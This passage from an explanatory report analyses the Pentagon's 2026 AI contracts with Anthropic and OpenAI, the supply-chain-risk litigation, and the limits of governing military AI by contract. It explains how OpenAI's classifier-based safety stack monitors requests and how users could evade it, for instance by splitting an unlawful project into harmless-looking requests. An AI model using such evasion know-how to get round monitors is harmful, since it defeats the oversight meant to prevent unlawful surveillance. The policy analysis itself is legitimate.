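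A House draft from June, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would pre-empt (override) state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Trump pursued the same aim by executive order in December 2025, directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to persuade a court that federal law already overrides it.

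SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The Pentagon could therefore exempt a particular developer from part of the California law by signing a contract whose terms strictly conflict with it.

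## The Pentagon's AI contracts of 2026: usage terms and vendor-run safeguards

In the Pentagon's AI contracts of 2026, developers tried to bind their customer, whereas in the earlier cases outsiders tried to bind a developer or the developer tried to bind itself. Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted to keep the US military from using their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic relied almost entirely on contract terms, while OpenAI accepted looser terms and added safety software that it runs itself. Within a single week, the government moved to shut Anthropic out and reached an agreement with OpenAI.

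### An ultimatum over two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

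In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a term that would let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Because Anthropic was worried about surveillance that might be legal, a promise to obey the law could not satisfy it on that issue.

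On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, whom the Trump administration calls the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The dispute reached a crisis in late February.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the term |
| 26 February | Amodei refused publicly |
| 27 February | President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk" and told military contractors to end all business with it. Hours after that, OpenAI announced its own agreement |
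| 2 March | OpenAI published amended terms |
| 3 March | Hegseth signed the formal designation |
| 4 March | Anthropic received notice of it. The Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" |

At the 24 February meeting, Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin pointed out that this would have meant treating the company as essential to national security instead of as a threat to it.

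### Why Anthropic could not enforce its limits

Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Once Anthropic had supplied a finished copy of the model, it could not see the military's prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov had a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic could not see the scores. Anthropic had also trained Claude to refuse some tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons, but this training did not enforce the two disputed limits.

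Anthropic could therefore learn of a breach only if someone told it, or if it asked. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports from the court record that Anthropic raised concerns with Palantir, a military contractor whose products include Claude, about the technology's role in the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that such questioning raised doubts about whether Anthropic might make its software stop working. Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to the technology's use in the operation, and Lin found no sign that the company had tried to stop it. The department used Anthropic's questions, one of the few ways it could check on its customer, as a reason to exclude the company.

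### OpenAI's three safeguards

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims that the agreement has "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments", including Anthropic's. OpenAI gives three reasons besides the contract's wording: its models run only in the cloud, it controls the safety software around them, and its staff with security clearances are involved.

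Because OpenAI's model runs in the cloud, the Pentagon cannot install it on a drone or missile, so a weapon that loses its communications link cannot keep using the model to choose targets. But a weapon with a working link could send images to a data centre and receive a target in return, so OpenAI goes too far in concluding that its model cannot power fully autonomous weapons under the agreement. An officer might also approve every target a model suggested without checking any of them. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026), an article in Lawfare, cites a Washington Post report that Claude was already generating proposed targets for the American campaign in Iran through Palantir's Maven system.

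The greater advantage of cloud deployment is that requests pass through software OpenAI runs. This "safety stack", which includes classifiers, can block an explicit request to pick a target and fire without human approval. It can also record patterns, such as one office submitting thousands of Americans' names.

But the software cannot detect how the military will use an answer. Suppose an analyst asks the model to find the numbers that appear in both of two sets of phone records. The request looks the same whether a court has approved a search for a foreign agent's contacts or the office is secretly tracking protesters. Even if OpenAI knew the purpose, the legality of the work might depend on a classified order that the company had never seen. An office could also split an unlawful project into many harmless-looking requests.

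Stricter blocking would interfere with lawful work. If the military sent a million requests a day and 100 served a forbidden purpose, a classifier that caught 90 per cent of those and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would flag 90 forbidden requests and about 10,000 lawful ones. Blocking every flagged request would stop work that a contract for "all lawful purposes" allows. If the software only recorded the flagged requests, staff would have to look for the 90 after the model had already answered.

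OpenAI's cleared engineers and safety researchers could investigate such alerts, improve the classifiers and warn their managers. OpenAI describes them as "in the loop", but its published terms do not let them veto an operation. A clearance also doesn't entitle them to know about every secret programme, so an engineer might help with a query and never learn how another office used the result. Tillipman reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions".

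OpenAI's limits were still easier to enforce than Anthropic's, because OpenAI can see and refuse requests and Anthropic could do neither. This helps most when a use is recognisable from the request. It helps much less with surveillance, which is often wrong because of its purpose. An inspector general or a congressional committee with access to the whole programme could judge its purpose better, but the published terms do not provide for giving OpenAI's records to either.

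### The contract before and after its amendment

OpenAI published extracts from the agreement on 28 February and new wording on 2 March.

| Subject | 28 February | 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information, consistent with existing legal authorities | No intentional use for domestic surveillance |
| Personal data bought from companies | Not mentioned | The ban on deliberate tracking and monitoring covers it |
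| The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies | Not excluded | The department affirmed that they would need a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | The model may not independently direct them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control | No new wording |

The amendment meaningfully changed the terms on surveillance. The original wording seemed to allow monitoring as long as it was constrained in some way. It also did not mention data that companies sell, such as location records, which can be bought without a warrant and can reveal a great deal about a person.

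The new wording bans only intentional surveillance, and Tillipman warns that this qualifier could make the ban meaningless. If an analyst asked the model to map a foreign suspect's contacts and the result included 200 Americans, the department could say that it had not intended to monitor them. The extracts do not define "domestic surveillance", so it is unclear from them whether the ban would cover this case.

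The weapons clause is narrower than OpenAI's stated principle. OpenAI says nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the clause applies only where existing rules require human control, and some of those rules are the department's own policies. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. The extracts support this only in part, because they give a date for the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons but not for the phrase "law, regulation, or Department policy".

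Critics argue that terms like these add little to the law. For example, one clause prohibits domestic law-enforcement work "except as permitted by" the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in policing, and other applicable law, all of which the Pentagon already had to obey. But repeating a law in a contract gives OpenAI a right to end the agreement if the department breaks that law. If the terms do freeze today's rules, they would also become stricter than the law whenever the government relaxed it. Both benefits depend on OpenAI learning of the breach and on its interpretation of the law prevailing over the Pentagon's.

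Tillipman attributes the amendment to a public backlash, in which hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position and a user boycott helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's store. The backlash improved the terms within three days, without prompting from a court or regulator. The latest wording in OpenAI's statement dates from 2 March.

### The Pentagon's case against a vendor's veto

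Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that uncertainty about whether a vendor will permit a lawful use is itself dangerous in a military operation.

As an example, Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had told the department to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. General Lemnitzer had similarly objected that nuclear locks might disable a weapon because the people with the code were out of reach. In this case, the department would have to reach company executives, who are neither elected nor under military command.

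This is a good reason for the Pentagon to avoid depending on Anthropic, but a weaker reason to punish the company, because the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. A company that declines to supply a service isn't setting military policy unless no other company can supply it.

The choice of OpenAI is also hard to reconcile with the fear that a vendor might interfere during an operation. Anthropic could not interfere with Claude once the Pentagon had it, whereas OpenAI runs and updates the software that decides which requests its model will answer. Tillipman suggests that the government accepted OpenAI's terms because they let the government interpret the law, which removes the risk of a vendor disabling a model during an operation. The terms may remove OpenAI's legal grounds for disabling its model, but OpenAI still has the technical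 means to do it.

### Two designations and two courts

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because Hegseth had designated it under two laws. One is a procurement statute that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from national security systems when "an adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert them. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use.

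Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it, which violated the First Amendment. She also found that openly insisting on contract terms was not sabotage, and that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors end all business with Anthropic. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could switch Claude off remotely, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version.

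The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which in April refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The court said Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, a D.C. Circuit panel upheld the designation by two votes to one (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. Lin had described one such incident, in which a health agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

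Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Bot Mutiny reports. Anthropic's inability to alter a delivered copy did not help its case, because the Pentagon would need new versions and Anthropic would train those too. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" as covering only deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

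Under the majority's reading, if training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, the safeguard itself can justify excluding the vendor. OpenAI's safety software, which the company can update at any time, seems to fit that description at least as well as Claude's training. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But in Lin's case the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models.

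On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. In early December 2026 the designation therefore still appears to bar the Pentagon and its contractors from using Claude in the department's systems. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with other agencies, as well as its business with Pentagon contractors that is unrelated to their work for the department.

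### Procurement as a substitute for law

Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, calls this way of governing military AI "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, so Anthropic's limits no longer applied once the Pentagon replaced the company. The parties can also amend a contract in private. A statute applies to the Pentagon whichever model it buys, and legislators debate it in public.

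The government is also an unusually powerful customer. Under an ordinary federal contract, it can order changes or cancel for its own convenience. A contractor that objects must usually keep working and seek money later, so a dispute over surveillance might not be resolved until years after the surveillance has ended. Many AI deals are reportedly "other transactions", which are flexible agreements outside the main procurement rules. These have only the dispute procedures that the parties negotiate. When the military gets a model through another company's product, the model's developer may not be a party to the contract that governs its use.

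OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the government broke the terms. Termination would come after the forbidden use and would also take the model away from lawful users. It may not be possible in wartime. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic had told commanders to stop using Claude, the administration would have used government powers to keep Claude until a replacement was ready.

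She thinks technical safeguards may be the most meaningful protection in OpenAI's agreement because they can stop a use before it happens. But the agreement permits all lawful uses and leaves OpenAI in control of its safety software, and the published extracts do not show which term prevails if the software blocks a lawful request. Hegseth's January memo directs officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which suggests the department would want the lawful use to prevail. The agency that manages civilian procurement has proposed a similar rule, under which AI systems could not refuse work because of a vendor's own policies.

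Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to settle these questions. A statute could ban particular kinds of surveillance, including some that are now legal, and no vendor would have to risk its business to defend the ban. Someone would still need access to classified programmes to check whether the Pentagon was obeying it.

### What a refusal costs

Losing its Pentagon agreement alone would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million over two years, but the company estimated that the full set of restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The government did not rebut this estimate, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. Anthropic was able to refuse because it had many other customers and, within a month, a court order in its favour. A smaller company that depended on military contracts would probably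 have given in. The government also had other ways to put pressure on a developer, such as the June order that took Anthropic's best models offline.

Anthropic also had some leverage. Hegseth wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, Michael was still negotiating the day after the formal designation, and by April the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's new Mythos model. This leverage made the government willing to keep dealing with Anthropic, but not to accept the company's two limits.

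OpenAI's control of its safety software constrains the Pentagon only while the Pentagon remains a customer. Altman told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to want them "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." If that rival's models became nearly as good, the Pentagon could ask OpenAI to turn off a classifier that blocked lawful requests. OpenAI would have to comply or withdraw, and if it withdrew, the Pentagon could give the work to a model without that classifier.
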